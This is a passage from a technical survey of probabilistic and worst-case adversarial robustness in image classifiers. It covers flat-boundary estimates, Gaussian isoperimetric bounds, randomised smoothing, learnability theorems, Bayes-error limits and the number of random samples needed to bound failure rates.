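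A test of this on real networks measured the smallest perturbation that changes the class within a random subspace with $m$ of the $d$ dimensions. If the boundary is flat, this perturbation should be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one overall, because projecting the shortest vector to the boundary onto a random subspace keeps only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length. On four image networks, the average was within 10% of the prediction for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of all dimensions. When $m=1$, the perturbation is restricted to a single random direction, and the factor is of order $\sqrt d$.

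Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared networks with the flat model using Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If the boundary is flat and a fraction $p$ of noisy copies are misclassified, the distance from the image to the nearest failure is exactly $t=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and 1% errors, this distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far.

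For each test image, the experiment found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest failure. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), the measured distance to the nearest failure was close to the flat model's prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with distances larger than predicted. Since the search can miss closer failures, the measured distances are upper limits.

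For a single image, the distance to the nearest failure can differ greatly from the flat model's prediction. Noise with $\sigma=0.08$ caused one panda photograph to be classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the flat model predicts a failure at distance 0.246. A search for that class found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong class found an "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance, but the prediction was based only on the rate of poodle errors.

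The handwritten digits of MNIST do not follow this pattern. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, an adversarially trained network that resisted small changes was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. On such simple images, a network can learn to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes and makes its decision boundary far from flat.

### A bound for every classifier

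One exact result needs no assumption about the boundary, but it concerns a different distance. Let $E$ be the set of all failing inputs, and let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy $x'$ of $x$, made with Gaussian noise, lands in $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Christer Borell, is

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{dist}(x',E)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

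The left side is the probability that a noisy copy lies within $t$ of some failure. Among all sets with the same probability as $E$, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when thickened by $t$ on all sides. The right side is the half-space's probability after thickening, so it is a lower limit for the left side. Setting the right side to one half shows that, for $p$ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$.

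With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of $p=1\%$, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a failure, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. Training can increase these distances only by lowering $p$, and $p$ must be tiny for the distances to be large. Even at $\sigma=0.6$, very heavy noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the median distance can exceed 5 only if $p$ is below $10^{-15}$.

The bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean input. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies with $\sigma=0.1$ would then fail, and the median copy would be only 0.16 from a failure, as the inequality requires, but the image itself would be 5.71 from the nearest one. Conversely, the thin spike that Bungert and colleagues described can reach the image while adding almost nothing to $p$. The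 violation probability alone therefore puts no useful upper or lower limit on the distance from the clean input to the nearest failure. Inferring a nearby failure from a 1% error rate also requires assuming that the boundary is roughly flat.

Ford and colleagues searched for failures around 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. For all five networks they studied, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure found was nearly as large as the inequality permits. Adversarial training increased these distances mostly by lowering the error rate on noisy images.

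### Errors spread over the data

A similar argument links ordinary test errors to nearby failures, with the data distribution in place of noise around one input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with inputs spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere an input lies on. They proved that if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most about

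$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}.$$

For $\mu=1\%$ this is about 0.10. A trained network made no errors on 20 million random inputs, yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, no two were closer than 1.25.

These errors are avoidable, and the theorem limits the distance only for a classifier that makes errors. A simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution with unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it got more than 300 of its 500 coefficients wrong and had adversarial examples, though its estimated error rate was $10^{-11}$ or lower. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also presents a method that classifies almost all points on the spheres correctly even under attack.

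Applying the argument to photographs requires knowing their distribution, whereas a tester who adds Gaussian noise knows the noise distribution exactly. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of failures that covered 1% of the MNIST digits, and the average distance to this set was 6.59, so a 1% error rate does not force failures to be close. But their trained network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and the average distance to its errors was 1.3.

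Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined this gap for larger images. An earlier theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers any classifier that gives a class less than half of the space of possible images. A random image of that class is then either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance $t$ of a different prediction, with probability at least

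$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi t^2}}{2\pi t},$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If the class fills the space evenly, $U=1$ and the bound is strong. But the measured classes are extremely compact. A box around all 96-by-96-pixel pictures of one kind of vegetable seed has a volume of roughly $10^{-35{,}000}$, on a scale where all possible images have volume 1. That makes $U$ so large that the bound drops below zero and rules out nothing.

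In their experiments, attacks nevertheless got easier as resolution increased. For a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image encoder, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough for attacks to succeed on 90% of seed images fell tenfold between 64-by-64 and 400-by-400 pixels. The total Euclidean length of the perturbation, however, roughly doubled, from 0.15 to 0.29, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes the trend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere result is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

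### When a low violation probability rules out every failure

Thin spikes are what prevents a small $p(x)$ from guaranteeing that a network has no failures near $x$. So suppose failures are never thin: every failure within radius $r$ of $x$ belongs to a ball of radius $s$ that lies inside the perturbation ball and contains nothing but failures. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius. A single failure therefore makes the violation probability under uniform noise at least $(s/r)^d$, and it follows that

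$$p(x)<\left(\frac{s}{r}\right)^{d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{no perturbation within radius } r \text{ fails.}$$

For $s=r/2$ and $d=3{,}072$, this threshold is $2^{-3072}$, or about $10^{-925}$, which is far too small to check by random sampling. A computer that had tested a billion perturbations every second since the Big Bang would have tested about $4\times10^{26}$.

Assuming thicker failures does not help, because any ball with a radius above $r/2$ that fits inside the perturbation ball must contain its centre. The centre is the clean input, which cannot be a failure because a failure is a change from the clean input's prediction. A radius of $r/2$ is therefore the most favourable case, and for $s=r/10$ the threshold is $10^{-3072}$.

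The argument is useful when perturbations have few parameters. Suppose a perturbation consists of a rotation, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, scaled so that the allowed combinations form a ball. Then $d=3$, and even $s=r/10$ gives a threshold of 1 in 1,000, which ordinary random testing can check against the failure rate.

The user still has to justify $s$. If the gap between the two top scores changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then every perturbation within $g/K$ of one that fails by a margin $g$ also fails. This radius shrinks to zero as $g$ does, so the argument can rule out only failures by a clear margin.

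### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a worst-case guarantee from random noise is to change the classifier. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier $G$ from an existing network $F$. To classify an input, $G$ adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs $F$ on every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class:

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[F(x+\varepsilon)=c\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

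Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee of this kind. If $F$ assigns class A to a share $q>1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$, then $G$ returns A at every input within Euclidean distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

To see why, move the input by some $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and A loses votes if the cloud now covers more of the region where $F$ gives another answer. The loss is greatest if $F$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all the other answers on the far side. Even then, A keeps a share

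$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<R$. A network with exactly this boundary is possible, so knowing $q$ alone cannot justify a larger radius.

With $q=1-p$, $R$ is the same expression as the isoperimetric bound. This expression gives the largest possible median distance from a noisy copy to a failure of $F$, and also a distance from the clean input within which $G$'s prediction does not change.

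This guarantee does not extend to the original network $F$. For example, $\sigma=0.5$ and $q=0.99$ give $R=1.16$, but $F$ may still fail at a point 0.01 away from $x$, because one bad point, or a thin spike of them, hardly affects the vote. Someone who certifies $G$ but then runs $F$ once per input to save time has no guarantee.

Running $G$ takes more computation than running $F$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to make a prediction using 100 noisy copies of an image, and 110 seconds to certify an image using about 100,000 copies. They also had to train $F$ on noisy images. They estimated $q$ from samples, so each certified radius held with 99.9% confidence. One of their classifiers was right on 67% of clean images, and right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. At a radius of 3, their best classifier was right and certified on 12%.

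A radius of 1 allows 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 brightness levels each, but if all 150,528 values of an image change equally, each can change by only two thirds of a level. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other noise distributions, as well as a series of negative results about the method. An attacker can also push the input to a point where two classes nearly tie, which leaves the winner of the vote unchanged but often makes a practical version of $G$ return no prediction.

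### An opponent who chooses the perturbation

Without smoothing, a low violation probability offers little protection from an opponent who knows the network, because the opponent does not draw perturbations from the tester's distribution and needs only one failure within radius $r$. If the decision boundary is flat and 99% of random perturbations of a small colour image leave the prediction unchanged, the opponent can change it with a perturbation about 4% of the permitted length.

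If the violation probability is one in a billion, an attacker guessing at random needs a billion attempts on average to find a violation. The network's gradient can shorten the search by indicating which direction to move. In the concentric-spheres experiment, such a search found errors within 1,000 steps that 20 million random inputs had missed.

An opponent limited to a small share of the directions can still find a failure nearby. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, an opponent confined to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times as long as the smallest one that causes a failure. For the flat boundary with 1% random failures, that length is $0.42r$, well inside the ball. With one random failure in a billion, it is $1.08r$, just outside the ball. Fawzi and colleagues restricted perturbations to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random,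 and found one that made a network classify a picture as "pineapple" while the picture looked unchanged.

### Rare failures without an opponent

Robey and colleagues defend tolerating rare failures because a few rare events account for many of the drawbacks of worst-case methods. The argument is sound if nobody chooses the perturbations and the tested distribution matches the real one, because the violation probability is then the actual failure rate. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the application. A thousand cameras that each record 30 frames per second produce a billion frames in about nine hours, so a failure probability of one in a billion per frame means two or three failures a day. A failure probability of 1% means 300 failures per second.

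The assumption about the distribution is harder to defend. Uniform noise rarely reaches the failures because it spreads its length over all directions, whereas many real disturbances, such as brightening, blurring and compression, move an image in particular directions. Uniform noise in 3,072 dimensions crosses the flat boundary at $0.108r$ once in a billion times. But a disturbance that always acts along the line through the input perpendicular to the boundary, with a size uniform between $-r$ and $r$, crosses it 45% of the time. Franceschi and colleagues cover the cases in between with a formula for correlated Gaussian noise, in which the factor of $\sqrt d$ shrinks towards 1 as the noise concentrates in the harmful direction.

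Ford and colleagues found by accident that a barely visible change can make a network fail even when no adversary chose it. Their ImageNet network, trained with Gaussian noise, classified 57% of heavily noisy photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 10% on a published version of the same test, which differed only in that its makers had saved the noisy pictures as JPEG files. The network recognised a space shuttle with 99% confidence in the original version but classified it as a "submarine" in the JPEG version. Because the pictures already carried heavy noise, the result is weak evidence about clean photographs.

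## Mathematical results on whether the weaker requirement is easier to learn

A network is trained on a finite set of examples but must be robust at inputs it has never seen. One reason to tolerate a few harmful perturbations is that this weaker requirement may be easier to learn, meaning that it reduces accuracy less and needs fewer examples than robustness to every perturbation. Mathematicians have proved this for some sets of classifiers and disproved it for others. The result depends largely on whether an input fails abruptly once its violation probability passes $\rho$.

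### Sample complexity, VC dimension and proper learning

In learning theory, a hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all networks with one architecture. A learner receives $n$ labelled examples drawn at random from the data distribution and returns a classifier. It succeeds if that classifier's error is, with high probability, at most $\eta$ above the lowest error in the class. The sample complexity is the smallest $n$ that is enough for every data distribution. If no finite $n$ is enough, the class is not learnable.

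For ordinary errors, a class is learnable exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by $\eta^2$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For example, the classifiers on a number line that answer A below some threshold and B at or above it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can never label the smaller of two inputs B and the larger A.

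A proper learner always returns a member of the hypothesis class. Ordinary training is proper because it returns a network with the architecture it started from. Randomised smoothing is usually improper because a single network of that architecture generally cannot compute a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

Under probabilistic robustness, a classifier fails on an input if it mislabels more than a share $\rho$ of the input's perturbations, and $\rho=0$ is essentially worst-case robustness. How hard it is to learn such a classifier depends on the patterns of passes and failures that the hypothesis class can produce, which can be far more varied than the patterns of labels.

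### Two cases in which tolerance helps

Robey and colleagues calculated the cost in accuracy for a simple model. Inputs of one class are a fixed vector $\mu$ plus standard normal noise in every coordinate, and inputs of the other are $-\mu$ plus the same noise. Perturbations are uniform in a Euclidean ball of radius $r<\|\mu\|$, and only linear classifiers are allowed. By the flat-boundary calculation, an input passes if it lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least

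$$v_\rho\approx\frac{r}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

The requirement therefore has the same effect as moving both class centres a distance $v_\rho$ towards the boundary. If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible share of failing inputs is $\Phi(v_\rho-\|\mu\|)$. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, this exceeds the lowest ordinary error by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. For $\rho=0$, $v_\rho=r$ in every dimension, so the gap stays constant. With $\|\mu\|=2$ and $r=1$, the failing shares are:

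| Requirement | $d=100$ | $d=3{,}072$ | $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the unaltered input | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| $\rho=1\%$ | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| $\rho=$ 1 in a million | 6.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| $\rho=0$ | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

All these figures are for the classifier whose boundary is halfway between the centres. It is optimal for every row, so even requiring worst-case robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy here. The optimal boundaries differ only if one class is more common. If one class makes up 10% of the data, requiring worst-case robustness moves the optimal boundary towards the rarer class and raises the ordinary error from 1.2% to 1.9%. Requiring probabilistic robustness instead, with $\rho=1\%$ and $d=3{,}072$, hardly moves the boundary, and the error stays at 1.2%.

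The result also assumes that $r$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. If the noise instead changes every coordinate by a fixed typical amount, the Euclidean radius grows as $\sqrt d$, $v_\rho$ stays constant, and the gap no longer vanishes.

Robey and colleagues also showed that tolerance can reduce the number of examples needed. For any $\rho_0$ below one half, they constructed a class whose sample complexity is of order $\log_2(1/\rho_0)/\eta^2$ at $\rho=0$, but only of order $1/\eta^2$ for tolerances between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$. The lower order matches the sample complexity for ordinary errors.

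The construction uses $m$ inputs, called centres, whose perturbation balls do not overlap, with $m$ about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)+1$. Each classifier is named by a string of $m$ binary digits. If the $i$th digit is 1, the classifier outputs 0 in a tiny region of its own inside the ball around centre $i$. It outputs 1 everywhere else. Suppose the correct output at every centre is 1 and a classifier passes at a centre only if it is correct on every perturbation. Classifier 0110 then fails at centres 2 and 3 and passes at the others, and the class as a whole can produce every pattern of passes and failures on the $m$ centres. But one classifier's regions never fill more than a share $\rho_0$ of any perturbation ball, so at tolerance $\rho_0$ every classifier passes at every centre.

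This result is less useful than it sounds, because at the tolerances where the class is easy to learn, all its members have the same probabilistic error, so a learner can pick one without looking at the data. The reduction is also small unless $\rho_0$ is tiny, since $m$ is 8 for $\rho_0=1\%$ and 21 for one in a million. Robey and colleagues write in their introduction that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, but they prove only that, for each $\rho_0$, some class has this property.

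### A class that no proper learner can learn

By contrast, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that for every $\rho$ with $0 \le \rho < 1$, no proper learner can learn some class of VC dimension at most 1 under the thresholded requirement. The perturbations are uniform noise in ordinary balls, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual perturbation distribution.

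Their construction also uses centres, binary names and tiny regions. It adds one larger region to each ball, with probability exactly $\rho$, in which every classifier answers 0. At a centre whose digit is 0, the violation probability is then exactly $\rho$, and the classifier passes. At a centre whose digit is 1, the tiny region pushes the violation probability just above $\rho$, and the classifier fails. With two centres, $\rho=1\%$ and tiny regions of probability 0.1%, the class looks like this:

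| Classifier | Violation probability at centre 1 | Violation probability at centre 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.0% | 1.0% | Passes at both |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.0% | Fails at centre 1 |
| 01 | 1.0% | 1.1% | Fails at centre 2 |
| 11 | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fails at both |

So two centres can produce all four patterns of passes and failures, and $m$ centres can produce all $2^m$. The labels themselves remain simple, because no pair of inputs can get all four combinations of labels. All classifiers output 0 in the larger regions, and only one outputs 0 in any given tiny region. Two inputs in tiny regions of different classifiers can therefore never both get a 0, and two inputs in the same classifier's tiny regions always get the same label.

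To defeat a learner that sees $m$ examples, Raman and colleagues use $3m$ centres and keep only the classifiers that fail at exactly $m$ of them. The distribution is uniform over $2m$ of the centres, and the correct label is always 1. One of these classifiers fails only at the $m$ centres that never occur, so its error is zero. The learner has to find it, or one nearly as good, without knowing which centres occur.

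The examples contain at most $m$ of these centres and give no information about the rest. The learner must return a classifier that fails at $m$ centres, and it does best to choose one that fails only at unseen centres. If it has seen $m$ different centres, half of the $2m$ unseen ones occur in the data. On average, $m/2$ of the failures are then at centres that occur, each with a share $1/(2m)$ of the data, so the expected error is 1/4. Therefore, for some choice of the $2m$ centres, the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

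The construction has a version for every sample size $m$. Raman and colleagues join all the versions into a single class, still with VC dimension at most 1, so no number of examples is enough.

This argument depends on the restriction to proper learners, because a classifier that always answers 1 would pass at every centre but is not in the class. In 2019, Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that finite VC dimension is enough for worst-case robust learning if the learner may be improper, but not if it must be proper. Raman and colleagues showed that finite VC dimension is still not enough for proper learning when the requirement tolerates a share $\rho$ of failures. Their class is artificial, though, so the theorem does not show that training fails for any real network architecture.

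The two papers are consistent, because each proves only that a class with certain properties exists. In the class of Robey and colleagues, the failing regions are too small to exceed a tolerance of $\rho_0$. Raman and colleagues add just enough failures at every centre to use up the tolerance, so that the tiny regions push the total over it.

The impossibility result also holds only if there are infinitely many perturbations. Raman and colleagues prove that when there are $K$ possible perturbations, a proper learner succeeds with a number of examples that grows at most as the VC dimension times $\ln K$. Digital images have finitely many perturbations. If each of 3,072 pixel values can change by a whole number of brightness levels, up to 8 in either direction, then $K=17^{3072}$ and $\ln K$ is about 8,700. For a perturbation with three parameters that take 100 values each, $\ln K$ is about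 14.

### Replacing the step with a ramp

The construction works because a change in violation probability from 1.0% to 1.1% turns a pass into a complete failure. A loss that rises gradually removes this jump. One choice is

$$\min\left\{\frac{p(x)}{\rho},\,1\right\},$$

which climbs in a straight line from 0 at $p(x)=0$ to 1 at $p(x)=\rho$. Bungert and colleagues show that this is what conditional value at risk, the substitute that Robey and colleagues use in training, becomes when the underlying loss is simply right or wrong.

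The ramp is a Lipschitz function, meaning that its slope has a limit $L$, here $1/\rho$. Raman and colleagues prove that for any Lipschitz loss of the violation probability, a class with finite VC dimension is properly learnable by choosing the member with the lowest average loss on the examples. Their proof measures the richness of a class by how well its members can match random coin flips. Let $\sigma_i=\pm1$ be the flips, $h(x)=\pm1$ a classifier's answer, and $g$ a random perturbation. Then

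$$\max_h\ \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\sum_i\sigma_i\,h(g(x_i))\Big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\max_h\sum_i\sigma_i\,h(g(x_i))\Big].$$

The left side uses one classifier to match the flips on average over all perturbations, while the right side can use a different classifier for each perturbation, so its match is at least as good. The right side is the richness of the original class on perturbed inputs, which a finite VC dimension keeps small. Applying a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$ multiplies the richness by at most $L$. A step function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the argument gives no bound for it.

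The number of examples guaranteed to be enough grows roughly as the VC dimension times $L^2/\eta^2$. $L^2$ is 1 for the plain average of the violation probability and 10,000 for the ramp with $\rho=1\%$. The guarantee therefore requires many more examples at strict tolerances, although real problems may need far fewer.

A learner can also keep the step if it compares its result with a slightly stricter standard. Raman and colleagues prove that if it minimises the number of training inputs that fail at tolerance $\rho^*<\rho$, then with enough examples its error at $\rho$ will be at most $\eta$ above the lowest error in the class at $\rho^*$. This follows because the result for Lipschitz losses applies to a ramp that rises from 0 at $\rho^*$ to 1 at $\rho$, and this ramp lies between the two steps. The sufficient number of examples grows as $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$, which is a factor of 40,000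 for tolerances of 0.5% and 1%.

The stricter standard can even be worst-case robustness. A learner that exactly minimises worst-case failures will then have an error at tolerance $\rho$ nearly as low as the lowest worst-case error in the class, without knowing the perturbation distribution. This guarantee is weak if every classifier in the class has a high worst-case error. It also assumes an exact search for the worst perturbation, which adversarial training only approximates.

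Averaging over perturbations can make even a class with infinite VC dimension learnable, though Raman and colleagues' example is degenerate. Each classifier outputs the sign of $\sin(\omega x)$ for some $\omega$, and perturbations multiply $x$ by a random number between −1 and 1. For any nonzero $x$ and $\omega$, half the perturbations give a positive sign and half give a negative one. The class is learnable because averaging removes the differences between its classifiers.

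### Robustness as a penalty on boundary length

Bungert and colleagues looked at the shape of the classifiers that the requirement favours. Their corrected loss, which also counts every misclassified unaltered input as a failure, splits into two parts for a problem with two classes:

$$\Pr\big[F(x)\neq c(x)\big]+\Pr\big[F(x)=c(x)\ \text{and}\ p(x)>\rho\big].$$

The first part is the ordinary error. The second is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie too close to the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat and the noise is uniform in a Euclidean ball, these inputs fill a strip of width $v_\rho$ on each side of the boundary. A longer boundary has a larger strip, and the strip contains more inputs where the data are dense.

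As $r$ shrinks, the second part divided by $r$ approaches the length of the boundary (its surface area in more than two dimensions), weighted by the density of the data. Bungert and colleagues prove this for smooth boundaries and continuous data densities. Training for robustness is then ordinary training plus a penalty on boundary length. Worst-case robustness also penalizes boundary length, but with a strip of width $r$. For $\rho=1\%$ and $d=3{,}072$, the probabilistic strip is $0.042r$ wide, which makes the penalty about 24 times weaker. This is the same $1/\sqrt d$ effect that keeps the loss of accuracy small in the Gaussian model.

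When $\rho \ge 1/2$, the step produces no penalty in this limit, whereas the ramp still does. The step also has a weakness at ordinary radii that does not appear in the smooth limit. Thin spikes of the wrong class lengthen the boundary but add almost nothing to the step's loss. With the ramp, every increase in a violation probability below $\rho$ adds to the loss.

Bungert and colleagues also prove that an optimal classifier exists for the ramp, and for any other non-decreasing concave function of the violation probability, with or without their correction. They have no such proof for the step when classifiers must answer A or B. Without an optimal classifier, training could keep lowering the loss with ever more intricate boundaries and never reach a minimum.

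They illustrate the difficulty with two data points of different classes whose perturbation balls overlap, and a tolerance $\rho$ equal to 0.9 times the overlap's share of a ball. A classifier can divide the overlap into stripes, half for each class. Each point then fails on only half of the overlap, which is within the tolerance, so the loss is zero. As the stripes become arbitrarily thin, they average out to a value halfway between the two classes, so the limit is not a classifier. Assigning the whole overlap to either class would make the other point exceed the tolerance. Optimal classifiers exist in this example, but the usual existence proof, which takes the limit of a sequence of ever better classifiers, fails.

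For soft classifiers, which return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a class label, an optimum exists even for the step, provided the set of classifiers contains its own limits. Neural networks with continuous activation functions and bounded weights meet this condition. Without a bound on the weights, a sequence of networks can approach a function with a sudden jump, which no network in the set can produce.

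Robey and colleagues intended $\rho$ to move the requirement gradually between worst-case robustness and ordinary accuracy. Bungert and colleagues prove that it does so with the ramp and the correction. The lowest achievable loss approaches that of adversarial training as $\rho$ falls to zero, and approaches the lowest ordinary error as $\rho$ grows without limit ($\rho$ may exceed 1 in the ramp's formula). Without the correction, no value of $\rho$ makes the loss measure ordinary accuracy, because the loss depends only on predictions for the perturbed copies, not the input itself.

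### Limits when classes overlap

Even with unlimited examples, some errors are unavoidable if the same input can belong to more than one class. The lowest possible error is called the Bayes error:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_k \Pr(\text{class }k\mid x)\Big].$$

Such ambiguity is common in photographs. When people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed about more than a third of them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a limit of this kind for worst-case robustness, and *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) derives one for the probabilistic version. Zhang and Sun count an input as a success if the network classifies it correctly and at most a share $\rho$ of its perturbations change the prediction.

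One can see where the limit comes from by asking how close two successful inputs with different predictions can be. Any point in the overlap of their perturbation balls counts as a failure for at least one of them. Under uniform noise, the overlap can therefore fill at most a share $2\rho$ of a ball. In the maximum norm the balls are cubes, and two cubes at distance $D$ overlap in at least a share $(1-D/2r)^d$ of their volume. So

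$$D\ \ge\ 2r\left(1-(2\rho)^{1/d}\right).$$

For $\rho=0$ this is $2r$, the separation that Leino and colleagues found for local robustness. For $\rho=1\%$ and $d=3{,}072$ it is only $0.0025r$.

Half of this distance is a smaller radius, $r(1-(2\rho)^{1/d})$, at which the cubes around successful inputs with different predictions do not overlap. One can therefore change the classifier to give a single prediction throughout each of these smaller cubes. Zhang and Sun prove the resulting limit: the best probabilistic accuracy at radius $r$ cannot exceed the best worst-case accuracy at the smaller radius. They also state that an optimal classifier has no failures within the smaller radius of a successful input. This is true of the changed classifier but not of every optimal one, because adding a tiny wrong region beside a successful input leaves probabilistic accuracy unchanged as long as the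 violation probabilities stay within $\rho$.

Zhang and Sun estimated the limits for four datasets with $\rho=10\%$. For CIFAR-10 they used $r=2/255$, which makes the smaller radius about a thousandth of one brightness level. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the probabilistic limit was close to the limit for ordinary accuracy and more than 27% above the limit for worst-case accuracy. The radius shrinks much less when there are few dimensions, to $0.55r$ for $d=2$. On an artificial dataset called Chan, the probabilistic limit was close to the worst-case limit and more than 20% below the ordinary one.

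They also argue that the best classifier gives each input the most common answer among its perturbations. Replacing trained networks' predictions with a vote over 100 perturbed copies of each input raised probabilistic accuracy for all 12 combinations of dataset and training method, by 1.58 percentage points on average. The largest gain, from 76.07% to 81.38%, was for a CIFAR-10 network trained with data augmentation.

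The estimated limits are only a rough guide to how much training could improve. The best method that Zhang and Sun tested on CIFAR-10 came within 0.2% of the limit, which puts it at about 91%. Robey and colleagues had already reported 91.45% at the same tolerance with a radius four times as large, though they did not require the unaltered image to be classified correctly. Zhang and Sun also note that a classifier fitted too closely to the sample can exceed the limit.

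## Statistical evidence: estimating the share of failures from random samples

The theorems on learning concern whole sets of classifiers, but someone deciding whether to use a particular network needs to know what share of perturbations make that network fail. The simplest way to estimate this is to draw random perturbations, run the network on each and count the failures. This works for networks of any size or design because the tester needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

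### Counting failures around one input

Suppose $n$ random perturbations of an input $x$ all leave the prediction unchanged. If the violation probability were $\rho$ or more, each draw would have passed with probability at most $1-\rho$, and all $n$ together with probability at most $(1-\rho)^n$. The tester can therefore claim $p(x)<\rho$ with statistical confidence $1-\delta$ if

$$(1-\rho)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\rho)}\ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\rho}.$$

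For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about $3/\rho$ draws without a failure. That is about 3,000 draws to claim a violation probability below $10^{-3}$, 3 million for $10^{-6}$ and 3 billion for $10^{-9}$, regardless of the number of pixels. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases the requirement to only $6.9/\rho$ draws, but each tenfold reduction in $\rho$ requires ten times as many draws.

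The 95% confidence applies to each input separately. If a tester checks 10,000 images and each has a violation probability just above the limit, about 500 will still pass. To be 95% confident about all 10,000 claims together, the tester can set $\delta$ to $0.05/10{,}000$ for each image, which raises the number of draws per image from $3/\rho$ to $12.2/\rho$.

Webb and colleagues reported that 5 billion draws took about twenty minutes with a small network of two hidden layers. With a network of 2 million parameters, 5 million draws took about an hour, so 3 billion would have taken 25 days for a single image.

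If some draws fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson limit. After $k$ failures in $n$ draws, this is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

If the violation probability were above the upper bound, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures would be below $\delta$. For $k=0$, this gives the zero-failure rule. To establish with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most $\rho$, a test that allows one failure needs about $4.7/\rho$ samples, and a test that allows two needs about $6.3/\rho$.

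Many papers use simpler inequalities, which can be far more expensive. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin to the observed failure rate $\hat p$:

$$p\ \le\ \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This margin is the same whether failures are common or rare. Chernoff bounds take the rarity of failures into account. A common simplified version replaces $(1-p)^n$ with the larger $e^{-np/2}$, which doubles the number of draws. For 95% confidence, the methods need the following numbers of draws without a failure:

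| Claim | Clopper–Pearson | Simplified Chernoff bound | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p(x)<1\%$ | 299 | 600 | 14,979 |
| $p(x)<10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | 5,992 | 1.5 million |
| $p(x)<10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 6 million | 1.5 trillion |
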